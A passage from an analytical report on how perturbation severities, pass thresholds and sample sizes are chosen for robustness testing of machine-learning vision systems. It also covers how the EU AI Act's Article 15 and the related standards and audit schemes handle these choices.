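Synthetic corruptions are more convincing for deciding where to look for failures. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used images that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen and from paper prints, under many camera settings and lighting conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it recognised when clean and applied nine synthetic corruptions at two severities. They then ranked the images by the probability the classifier still gave the right answer.

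If a tester can photograph only a fifth of the images again, a random choice would find about 20% of the failures. Under mild conditions, the fifth that did worst in the synthetic test contained 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints. The fifth with the lowest model confidence on the clean images contained 58% and 36%. For the most extreme prints, the synthetic ranking was hardly better than chance. A common list can therefore help testers find more failures with a limited number of real tests, but it doesn't replace those tests.

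### A required core with additions for the application

These results suggest a mixed rule. Thomas and colleagues recommend something similar for research, with simple filters for breadth, physical simulations for particular mechanisms, and real recordings as a check. For an assessment, the rule might look like this:

1. A committee sets a core of families, severities and metrics for one task and one type of sensor, such as cameras that read traffic signs. Every provider runs the whole core and publishes each result separately.
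2. The provider derives further families from its operating domain, gives reasons for them, and compares the most important ones with real recordings.
3. The assessor adds a few families from the same domain, which the provider learns about only after it has finished training the model.

The third part is a reserve of unseen corruptions, which addresses the problem of training for the list. Mintun and colleagues propose such a reserve and warn that its corruptions must differ from the known ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four spare corruptions with ImageNet-C, but these resemble the main 15 too closely to work as a reserve. The reserve also has to be fair, so an assessor should not fail a warehouse camera because of snow. Once providers know about a family of corruptions, the assessor must replace it.

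Testing a model on the core would usually take a computer less than an hour, since 15 families, five severities and 1,000 photographs require 75,000 predictions. Besides making results comparable, the core would prevent a supplier of sign readers from quietly omitting fog, because the fog result would be in the report. If that result were bad, the supplier would have to explain why its customers need not worry.

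Choosing the core is harder, because dropping families that give nearly the same results may not shorten it much. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in photographs, measures how similarly each pair of 23 corruptions affects a range of models. Only eight of the 253 pairs had a correlation of 0.80 or more. For this task, at least, a short core would miss a lot, which is a good reason not to rely on the core alone.

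The core works better as a set of results that makers must disclose, with the verdict based on the families of perturbations that matter in use. A single pass mark for the whole core would require a reader for a car park to withstand conditions it never meets, and a maker of motorway systems might think that passing was enough. Committees would also find disclosure easier to agree on, because which kinds of blur a camera produces is mostly a technical question, while a pass mark involves deciding how many errors society should accept. NTIA's *Role of Standards*, from a US government agency for telecommunications, observes that standards bodies hesitate to settle questions of policy and values on their own and may not be equipped to do so.

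The second part of the rule still leaves much to the provider. A company that derives its perturbation families badly will still have respectable core results to present alongside its weak analysis, and a hurried assessor may look only at the core results. The rule also suits cameras better than loan models or chatbots, for which there is less agreement on what a typical disturbance is.

### Evidence that would support the mixed rule

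None of these studies compares a mixed rule with its two alternatives, and a careless comparison would favour the mixed rule. If a model must pass both the core and the derived tests, failing either is enough for rejection. For that reason alone, the mixed rule will catch more bad models, but it will also reject more good ones.

A fair trial could use 40 traffic-sign readers from different suppliers. The suppliers would know the core a year in advance, to give them time to train for it, and would derive their own perturbation families as they would for a real assessment. After they handed over their final models, an independent laboratory would record how each one performed on real roads through a winter. Each rule would then reject the same number of models, say the ten with the worst results on its tests. It would be encouraging for the mixed rule if seven of the ten models it rejected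 were also among the ten worst on the road, compared with four for the core and five for the suppliers' own tests. With only 40 models, such a gap could still be luck, so somebody would have to repeat the trial for another task.

The laboratory should also predict each model's performance drop on the road, first from its clean accuracy alone, then with the core results added, and finally with the derived results added as well. If the core results improve the prediction only for models whose suppliers had not trained for the core perturbations, a published core will soon stop being useful. If the derived perturbations don't improve the prediction further, providers could skip the analysis used to choose them.

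Researchers could run a smaller trial now with the photographs that Agnihotri and colleagues used. Several teams would receive a description of the cameras and the weather, but not the photographs, and derive their own tests. The results for fog and night would matter most, because the common list did worst there. If the teams' tests predict the models' results in fog no better than the 0.349 that ImageNet-C's fog achieved, deriving perturbation families for each application is not worth much in its present form.

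## What could fix the severities and the pass mark

Teams that derive their own tests have to decide how strong each perturbation should be and how much performance a model may lose. They could find better grounds for a severity range than an engineer's opinion in measurements of real operating conditions, experiments on what people can still recognise, distances between classes in the data, or assumptions about an attacker's capabilities.

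### Conditions measured in use

A provider with good records can use them to set the severities. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, did this for a traffic-sign reader in German cars. They combined past weather data from the German weather service with street locations from OpenStreetMap to produce 2.7 million realistic settings. Each setting fixes the strength of nine image defects, such as rain, darkness, haze, dirt on the lens and motion blur. They applied 28 randomly drawn settings to each of 392 series of test photographs, where each series shows one sign as a car approaches it.

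With this method, common conditions appear in the test more often than rare ones. The provider also doesn't have to choose which conditions to combine, because a rainy night in the records adds both rain and darkness to the image.

However, random draws contain few extremes. The test used 392 × 28 = 10,976 draws, so a condition found in one in 10,000 settings would appear about once, far too rarely to show how the model performs under it. A provider that wants to test the extremes separately still has to choose a cut-off, as carmakers do with JAMA's physical ranges.

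Weather records also don't show how much dirt is on a particular lens or how a given rainfall in millimetres affects a picture. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) translates some operating conditions into properties of the image. Its detector has to handle objects of 20 to 400 square pixels, and the picture's mean brightness has to be within a set range. A customer can check both on its own pictures without weather data. But mean brightness is a crude measure, because an evenly grey picture can have the same mean as one that is half glare and half shadow.

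### What people can still recognise

Another approach is to expect a model to recognise whatever a person can. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a requirement that a computer can check. The researchers used a safety checklist for machine vision to select eight image changes: brightness, contrast, defocus blur, frost, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. About 2,000 people recruited online looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures for each change, and five people judged every picture. A smaller experiment used four of the changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry-looking pictures.

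A program's settings are a poor measure of severity here, since the same increase in brightness improves a dark picture and ruins a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visual change:

Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Δ is 0 when a picture has lost nothing visible and 1 when it has lost everything. Hu and colleagues sorted the pictures by Δ and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly:

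| Change | Limit for ImageNet | Limit for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The limits differ so much between the image collections that a provider can't simply copy them for its own images. They also depend on which measure of human performance has to hold. On ImageNet, people's accuracy held until a contrast change of 0.77, but the consistency of their answers before and after the change began to fall significantly at a change of 0.28.

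Hu and colleagues then tested 13 trained models. Within the human limit, a model had to be at least as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals, and none met this requirement with 95% confidence. That result sounds worse than it is. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by only 0.45 percentage points under noise, with a standard error of 0.61. The upper bound for the drop is

0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points

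and the model passes only if this bound is zero or less. Even a model with no true drop would fail 95% of such tests, whereas ResNet-50 would have passed with a tolerance of two points. The experiment with people gave a reason for the severity range, but none for allowing no drop at all.

Because a statistical test sets the human limit, the limit also depends on the number of participants. With more participants, a smaller decline in accuracy becomes significant, so the limit falls and the test becomes easier for models, even if human perception is unchanged. The effect may be modest, since subsets with 60% of the pictures gave similar curves. A provider could avoid it by defining the limit as a fixed loss of human accuracy, such as five percentage points.

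A follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared models and people over the whole range of visual change. It had 7,718 participants and used 14 corruptions and 16 object categories. For the nine corruptions from ImageNet-C, the benchmark's five severity levels covered between 33% of the range (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). The benchmark had almost no mild cases of Gaussian noise, which changed the ranking of some models.

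None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the full range of Gaussian noise, but the best three beat people when the noise was very strong. People did about equally well with four kinds of noise. Under strong noise, the models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian. A provider can therefore save money by using one human limit for all four kinds, but has to test the model on each.

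Assessors can also find a human limit with much less work. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes testing software for which three assessors independently increased each perturbation until they could no longer tell with confidence what a driver should do. The software's maximum is just below the point they agreed on, and the range is divided into five equal levels. An assessor could repeat this in an afternoon, though three people may not be typical of drivers.

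A limit based on human perception doesn't show what conditions a system will meet in use. People can read heavily compressed pictures that a given camera would never produce. Human perception is also no guide to lidar or radar data, and a car may have to detect an obstacle in fog its driver can't see through. Measures of visual change also have gaps. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several such measures with human vision and found none that responded to shifts, rotations and colour changes as people do.

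### The distance between classes

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, needed neither field measurements nor participants. They took the severity from the dataset:

*ε* = ½ × the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes

In CIFAR-10, the closest two pictures of different classes differ by 54 brightness steps out of 255 in the colour value where they differ most. If noise changes each colour value by at most half that (*ε* = 27 steps), the noisy versions of a cat and a dog cannot overlap. A perfect model could then classify them all correctly, so any loss of accuracy is avoidable in theory.

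The score is the relative change in accuracy:

MSCR = (accuracy with noise − clean accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

Siedel and colleagues trained the same network with different amounts of noise and averaged 20 runs for each:

| Maximum noise in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise up to 27 steps | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 18 steps | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
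| 27 steps | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 38 steps | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The MSCR clearly separates the network trained without noise from the others. But a customer who saw only the MSCR would buy the wrong network, because the one with the best score has the lowest clean accuracy and is also four points less accurate on noisy pictures than the network trained with 18 steps.

The limit depends on a single pair of pictures, so one near-duplicate with a wrong label would shrink it almost to zero. Adding pictures to the collection can lower the limit but never raise it. Siedel and colleagues saw no distinctive change in accuracy at 27 steps, and they recommend testing with the real corruptions if a provider knows them. Distances between pixel values also correspond poorly to blur or fog.

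Class distance is more convincing as a check on the labels. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to decide how far an input can be altered and still be assumed to have the same correct answer. The paper takes the frequency of each kind of input from a separate description of how customers use the system.

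### An attacker's assumed means

For attacks, a provider that knows enough about access to its system and the attacker's costs can derive the largest change and the amount of computing from its threat model. Researchers mostly use conventions instead. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual limits for CIFAR-10 as 8 brightness steps for each colour value, or 0.5 for the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1).

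Researchers have linked the limit of 8 steps to what people cannot see, but Siedel and colleagues note that an exact visibility threshold is hard to justify. Invisibility also matters only to an attacker who has to hide the change, and someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign does not care whether drivers notice it.

Copying a convention to another kind of picture can make the test much weaker. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. An overall change of 0.5, spread evenly, alters each of them by

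0.5 ÷ √3,072 × 255 = 2.3 steps

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same limit allows only 0.3 steps for each.

In this later work, Siedel and colleagues dropped the class distance and chose noise levels that looked almost invisible on a small sample of pictures. They regard robustness to such noise as a minimum requirement. A standard CIFAR-100 network failed this requirement because the noise raised its error rate by about 12%, from 23.2% to roughly 26%.

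The results from 2022 show how much the choice of limit matters. The table gives the accuracy of the network trained without noise, under random noise of about the strength that each basis suggests:

| Basis for the limit | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that looks invisible | About 2.5 steps | 91.5% | 0.2 points |
| Customary limit for attacks | About 8 steps | 89.2% | 2.5 points |
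| Half the class distance | 27 steps | 59.3% | 32.4 points |

With a threshold of 10 points, the network passes at the first two limits and fails by a wide margin at 27 steps. A real attack limited to 8 steps would do far more damage than random noise. For ordinary disturbances, measured conditions are the best of the four bases because only they reflect what customers will encounter. A human limit is a reasonable substitute when nobody has records, and a tester can use the class distance to tell when noise may have changed the correct answer.

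### A threshold from a tolerable risk

Once the severity is settled, the provider could derive its threshold from the harm that the whole system may cause. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots on the ground when their aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in camera images. The derivation starts with the aircraft:

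1. Losing the warning is a minor failure, because the pilot should see the sign anyway. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which traces the failure back to its possible causes, allots 4 in 10,000 flights to signs that the AI component misses.
3. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the target to 2 in 10,000.
4. The component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms it if the network has detected it in enough of them.

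Suppose that six detections are enough (this figure is invented). The component then misses a sign when the network fails on at least 7 of the 12 images. If errors in different images are independent, the network can miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet the target, since

*P*(at least 7 misses in 12) = 0.00016

That threshold is surprisingly lenient, and fog could make it far too lenient, because a sign hidden by fog in one image is probably hidden in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses a sign in either all 12 images or none, so the component misses 12% of signs, 600 times the target. A perturbation test for this system should therefore count missed signs in realistic image sequences as well as missed images.

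Each step requires a judgement. The failure is minor only if pilots keep looking for signs, and they may look less carefully once they are used to the warning. Someone also has to decide how to divide the permitted risk among the components, and halving the target would not be enough at an airport with eight signs on the route.

The derived threshold may also apply to the wrong measure. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) applied 72 perturbations to camera and lidar data, on recordings and in a real Volkswagen on a 450-metre street. Some camera perturbations that caused only small average errors on the recordings led to unstable steering and failures on the road, while others that strongly affected the model hardly affected the driving. An average steering error of 1 degree can come from a 1-degree error in every picture, or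 from a 20-degree error in one picture out of 20 and none in the rest. The study covers only two driving systems on one street, but it shows that a carmaker should check a component's threshold in the whole car.

A model can even meet a threshold by doing very little. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar detectors that reject uncertain detections. Their target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame, averaged over all frames. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero. With a limit of 10%, a detector that accepts something in only 9% of frames would pass even if everything it accepted was wrong. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that the system keeps. In their experiments, the settings that still met the limit after a change of conditions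 rejected most correct detections.

### Comparison with people or an earlier system

If nobody can agree on a tolerable risk, a provider can use existing performance as the reference. Dong and colleagues propose that an AI system should be "globally at least equivalent" to a system without AI or to a human. This avoids putting a value on an injury, since society already accepts the old risk to some extent.

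The word "globally" allows trade-offs between conditions. Suppose an older sign reader gets 80% of signs right in noise and 88% in fog, and its replacement gets 92% and 82%. If both conditions are equally common, the average rises from 84% to 87%, although drivers in fog are worse off. The company has to decide whether better results in noise can make up for that. It also has to choose what to compare the new sign reader with. An outdated sign reader is easy to match, and an online participant who sees a picture for a fifth of a second is easier to match than an attentive driver.

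Shen and colleagues offer a score for such comparisons:

HMRI = 1 − (average lead of people over the model) ÷ (average human accuracy)

Both averages cover the full range of visual change, and parts of the range where the model is better don't cancel parts where it is worse. So a score of 1 means the model is at least as good as people throughout the range. For glass blur, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.57, and 0.77 after retraining on about 12,000 pictures. But the score doesn't show whether 0.77 is enough for a car. Requiring 1 would be a clear rule, though it could reject systems that do more good than harm.

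### Scores built from ratings

Some questions about risk have no good numerical answer, and a provider may turn to a scoring scheme. It rates the system on a few scales, combines the ratings and reads the required robustness from a table. Take a scheme with ratings from 1 to 4 for the frequency of a disturbance and for the harm that an error does (the figures are invented):

| Disturbance | Frequency | Harm | Sum | Product |
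|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Sensor noise | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Fog and noise need the same robustness if the company adds the ratings, but noise needs more if it multiplies them. Adding is correct when each step on a scale multiplies frequency or harm by the same factor, such as ten, because expected harm is the product of the two and the ratings then work like logarithms. Most people who fill in such a form will not have thought about this.

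The company still needs a table that turns a score of 5 into, say, a maximum drop of 3 points. Whoever writes the table decides how much risk is acceptable, and an assessor who checks only the ratings will miss that decision. One advantage of the scheme is that the same table applies to every product, so the company can't easily relax it for one that is about to fail.

### How many tests a pass needs

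Even a well-founded threshold is of little use if the test is too small. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 2% and the model fails one test in 100. The measured rate is 1%, which looks like a pass. But the true rate may be higher, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which so good a result would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7%, more than twice the limit. The sample sizes for the pedestrian detector assumed no failures. Each failure raises the number of independent tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a threshold:

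| Failures in the test | Below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

A provider with a good model can benefit from choosing a larger test than the smallest one. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of completing 149 tests without a failure. With 1,000 tests, it can fail up to 12 times and still show a rate below 2%, which gives it about a 79% chance of passing.

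For a performance drop, where *a* answers change from right to wrong and *b* from wrong to right,

standard error = √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

With *a* = 60, *b* = 20 and *n* = 1,000 photographs, the drop is 4 points and its upper bound is about 5.5 points, so the model would fail a limit of 5 points. An assessor can't calculate the upper bound from the two accuracy figures alone, so the provider should also report *a* and *b*.

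All these figures assume that tests are independent, but frames from a moving car often are not. A detector that misses a lorry in one frame will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. Patel and Jung compared two ways of counting on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Neither dataset had enough whole recordings to show that a detector met any of the target limits. When they counted single frames instead, the same data seemed sufficient to show that some limits no longer held in rain or at a greater distance.

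For example, Groß and colleagues use 392 series of traffic signs, with 28 settings for each series and ten pictures for each setting, or 109,760 pictures in total. If a model made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.003% counting by picture and 0.76% counting by series. The right figure lies somewhere in between, because a new weather setting adds some information but the sign stays the same.

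Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a model passes by chance. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the company runs 14 tests with fresh data and reports only the best one, the chance rises to 51%, so an assessor needs to know about every attempt.

Patel and Jung use a decision rule with three outcomes, which would suit perturbation tests in general. If the upper bound on the failure rate is within the limit, the model meets the target. If the lower bound is above the limit, it doesn't. Otherwise the data are insufficient, as they are when a model fails once in 100 tests and the limit is 2%. They reapply the rule in every new condition, because a result from clear weather gives no statistical assurance about rain. ISO 21448 contains an example of a statistical argument, but the example assumes a single environment.

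### Which documents ask for a bound

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 does not require a confidence bound for performance drops or failure rates, so one failure in 100 tests meets a limit of 2%. The draft lists statistical hypothesis testing only among the methods for estimating the probability of rare failures. It recommends that the content of the test data be independent of the training data as far as reasonably practical, but does not recommend that the tests be independent of each other.

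An assessor who applies the draft can still argue for a bound, because the provider must consider good practice when it sets the threshold. It is less clear whether the documents from DIN, BSI and Fraunhofer require a bound. Poretschkin and colleagues call for a data coverage target, and a provider could state it as a minimum number of independent tests.

The rule would be easy to follow for artificial perturbations. The traffic-sign company could take 149 photographs of different signs and apply every family and severity to the same photographs, because it makes a separate claim about each condition. Real fog would take more work, because the company would have to photograph at least 149 signs in it, on enough different days that the result doesn't depend on a single fog bank.

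## Whether certification and the EU AI Act can rest on tests the provider chooses

A company that photographs 149 traffic signs in fog does so voluntarily or because a contract requires it. The EU AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. But the Act does not list perturbations or set a threshold, and the European standards that could do so are late.

### What Article 15 requires

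The duty is in Article 15, which has five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | The level, and how to measure consistency |
| 2 | The European Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods | Which ones, and by when |
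| 3 | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | The choice of metric |
| 4 | Systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Perturbation families, severities and thresholds |
| 5 | Resilience against attackers, with measures that suit the circumstances and risks | Attacks, perturbation sizes and thresholds |

An accidentally blurred picture falls under paragraph 4 and an adversarial example under paragraph 5. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* interprets paragraph 4 as specifying what "appropriate" means for robustness. On this reading, the Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because providers have more control over ordinary faults than over what attackers do.

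Nobody can apply "as resilient as possible" literally, because Article 15 also requires accuracy, and the networks Siedel and colleagues trained with more noise were less accurate on clean pictures. Article 8 softens the duty by referring to the intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 does so by accepting some remaining risk and a balance between requirements. A provider may therefore stop at a certain level of robustness but must be able to justify it.

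The Act applies to the whole system, whereas most robustness research tests only the model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* concludes that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. Paragraph 4 lets providers achieve robustness through backups, so a weak model can be acceptable if the system detects a bad image and asks for a new one. The provider then has to test how reliably the system detects bad images.

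### When the duty starts

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit checks and university admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Cars have their own approval rules, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

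Missing standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards to support the Act. The request includes separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can also comply without the standard but must then show by other means that its system meets the requirements.

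CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published only one of the requested standards, which covers quality management. That standard concerns how a provider organises its work, so it won't specify how much noise a model has to withstand.

### The European drafts

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to become the basic European standard for assessing accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the Serbian standards body ISS, still describes this earlier plan. The standard was to contain "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular uses, which sounds more like a procedure than a list of perturbations.

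The number prEN 18229-2 now belongs to a draft on transparency, according to a list by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Accuracy is now Part 4 of the series and robustness is Part 5, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project. CEN and CENELEC have not published a draft of Part 5, so providers have no European specification of perturbations, severities or thresholds to follow, and are not formally asked to justify their own.

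The quality management standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to publication. At that pace, Part 5 would appear in January 2030, after both dates on which Article 15 starts to apply. The committee may well work faster this time because it can build on its earlier work. But to be ready for December 2027, it would have to finish within 16 months of starting.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is further along. CEN sent it to its members for comment in May 2026 and has published the table of contents, introduction and some definitions. A provider first identifies the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, much as under DIN SPEC 92001-2, then selects measures and tests them. The clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about what the attacker knows, and another clause covers acceptance criteria.

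The headings include no attack, perturbation size or pass mark. The whole clause on adversarial testing is about a page long, which would leave very little room for figures that suit images, speech, text and tables. The introduction also allows a provider to replace techniques that are not "reasonably attainable" with other measures, if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This is fair to a small firm with an unusual product, but an evasive provider could use it to argue against techniques it could reasonably apply.

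The definition of an adversarial example requires "a small perturbation" but gives no measure of "small". A provider could argue that a large sticker on an object is not small and leave it out of its tests. An assessor could respond that the sticker falls under the draft's broader term "model evasion", which has no size limit.

This draft covers only deliberate attacks. Part 5 covers noise, blur and worn sensors, so the stricter duty in Article 15 has the less advanced standard.

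### Spain's guideline

AESIA's guideline on robustness, revised in December 2025, came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with the authorities. AESIA states that the guideline is not legally binding and neither replaces nor develops the law. Following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

The method is essentially ISO/IEC's six-step workflow from Part 1. Most of AESIA's examples of image perturbations are also in ISO/IEC's Annex A, though AESIA adds drops of liquid on a lens. The provider chooses the metrics and sets the minimum acceptable values, which it must document. If the system cannot guarantee those values, the provider must make it possible to alert a human operator or shut the system down.

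A more original example is a test of software that helps the police recognise false crime reports. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces a random 5% of the words in each with words from a broad Spanish vocabulary, and studies how the output changes. AESIA does not specify how many altered copies to make or how many changed answers to accept.

Random replacement has a serious weakness because it can make the report describe a different event. If "knife" becomes "umbrella", for example, the software may be right to change its answer. A tester could avoid this by using synonyms and typing errors, which don't change the right answer.

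The results also need to be separated for true and false reports, because AESIA considers it especially serious if the software labels a true report false. Suppose the software's answer changes for 40 reports in a test of 500 true and 500 false ones. The overall failure rate is 4%, but if all 40 are true reports now labelled false, the rate is 8% for people who reported a real crime.

Missing data is another perturbation that lists of image filters leave out. In AESIA's example of a system that ranks employees for promotion, some employees have incomplete records, so the system flags anyone with less information than average. A tester could delete entries from complete records and see how far those employees move in the ranking.

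AESIA's advice on certification is less useful. AESIA suggests the Hippocratic License and the RAIL licences, which restrict how people may use software. None of these licences requires a robustness test, so a provider could adopt one without learning how its model handles noise.

### TÜV Austria: define where the test data come from

The catalogue from the testing company TÜV Austria is much stricter about data and statistics. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider has to define the application domain in three parts. The first describes the intended use and operating conditions. The second gives technical requirements for the inputs, such as camera settings. The third is a sampling procedure that another team could follow to draw independent test data.

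In their example, a model looks for scratches on metal parts, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If the tester picks parts at random, the model can reach an accuracy of 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, an accuracy of 80% means the model judges at least 60% of red parts correctly. What the accuracy figure shows about red parts therefore depends on how the tester picks the parts.

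The definition is still open to interpretation, and people may disagree on whether a slightly rusty part belongs to the domain. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from consumer law and ask how an average informed user would understand the definition. This gives an assessor grounds to reject a strained interpretation, although it won't settle every dispute.

The provider derives minimum performance requirements from its business case, the law and a risk analysis, then has to show statistically that the model meets them. If the requirement is an accuracy above 90%, 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough to show this at the usual 5% significance level, but 188 out of 200 are.

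When a provider tests many requirements, Schweighofer and colleagues want it to limit the chance of even one false success. The simplest method divides the allowed chance, here 5%, by the number of requirements. For 50 combinations of perturbation and severity, each with a failure limit of 5%, the model would then need 135 trials without a failure per combination instead of 59. This is stricter than necessary if the certificate requires the model to meet all 50 limits. Even with 59 trials per combination, a model that exceeds one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and so at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate.

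Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as maintaining performance when inputs deviate from the application domain. If the domain includes rain, handling it is therefore part of ordinary performance, and the test data should contain real rain in a realistic proportion, which removes the temptation to simulate rain with a filter. But a rare condition then has little effect on the overall score, so the provider needs a separate requirement for it.

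For inputs outside the domain, the provider has to define scenarios, collect test data for each, and show that the system detects such inputs and falls back to safe behaviour. For attacks, the provider must identify possible routes and a way to measure perturbation size, consider defences, and test the model with state-of-the-art attacks. Running only the Fast Gradient Sign Method could satisfy ISO/IEC's draft, but not these requirements. The provider still chooses the maximum perturbation size, because the catalogue does not prescribe one.

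### What the auditors found

Most of the typical faults that TÜV Austria finds in its audits are basic. Some developers used filters to simulate operating conditions instead of collecting images in them, so the model was neither trained nor tested on images from the real conditions. Others trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland for a product meant for all of Europe. Frames from the same video ended up in both the training and the test data, which makes a model look better than it is. Test sets were too small. Developers also overlooked the risk of attacks or, because the model's overall score looked good, ignored edge cases in which it clearly failed.

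Schweighofer and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that sell such audits, do not say how often these faults occur. But the faults are specific, and the one about filters fits Agnihotri and colleagues' finding that synthetic fog was a poor guide to real fog. An auditor can also find most of the faults without knowing the right severity or threshold, which is a good argument for outside audits even when providers choose the tests.

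TÜV Austria's certificate confirms that a system meets the catalogue's requirements. The scheme is not accredited, and the certificate does not replace the conformity assessment under the AI Act.

Cognigy's *Explainable AI*, a published account of an AIC4 audit, contains much less about testing. It describes how the audit firm PwC examined Cognigy's software for customer-service chatbots and phone bots. PwC first checked the design and implementation of the measures, then checked a few months later whether they worked in practice. AIC4 requires the provider to develop suitable tests for attacks and run them regularly. Cognigy names none of its perturbations, severities or thresholds, so a company that wants a phone bot cannot learn from the account how often the bot misunderstands callers on a bad line. A careful customer would ask for the full audit report, which describes PwC's work in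 more detail.

Providers usually go through a trial assessment with the auditor first, so that they can fix problems before they appear as exceptions in the final report. Customers may therefore never hear about tests that the system failed in the trial. Cognigy claims that auditors can now officially confirm an AI service's trustworthiness, although BSI considers it an open question whether robustness can be audited.

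### One certificate, two tests

ISO/IEC's case against a universal list is even stronger for a law as broad as the AI Act, which has to work for credit scoring, exam marking and medical imaging. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that even minor changes in operating conditions can require very different evaluations. Open rules are also easier to keep current. If a standard had fixed a list of attacks in 2023, providers could still be testing against those attacks today, while a rule that refers to the state of the art lets an assessor ask for tests against newer ones.

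The cost appears when a customer compares certificates. Suppose two companies sell software that finds broken bones in X-ray images (the performance figures are invented). A lower dose of radiation makes the image noisier:

relative noise = 1 ÷ √(share of the normal dose)

Both companies promise that the share of fractures found will fall by less than 5 percentage points, and each chooses the lowest dose for its test.

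| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest dose tested | 80% of normal | 25% of normal |
| Increase in relative noise | 12% | 100% |
| Performance drop in the test | 1 point | 4 points |
| Performance drop at half the normal dose | 6 points | 2 points |

Both products pass, and company A's result looks better, but a children's hospital that often uses half the normal dose should buy from company B. Company A may have chosen its tests honestly, because its first customers mainly examined adults at close to the normal dose. If a European standard required providers only to justify their choice of tests, both products could receive the same presumption of conformity.

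The problem is worse when no outsider checks the justification. For most uses in Annex III, the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Authorities can examine the documentation later, but by then the system may have made thousands of decisions about loans or jobs.

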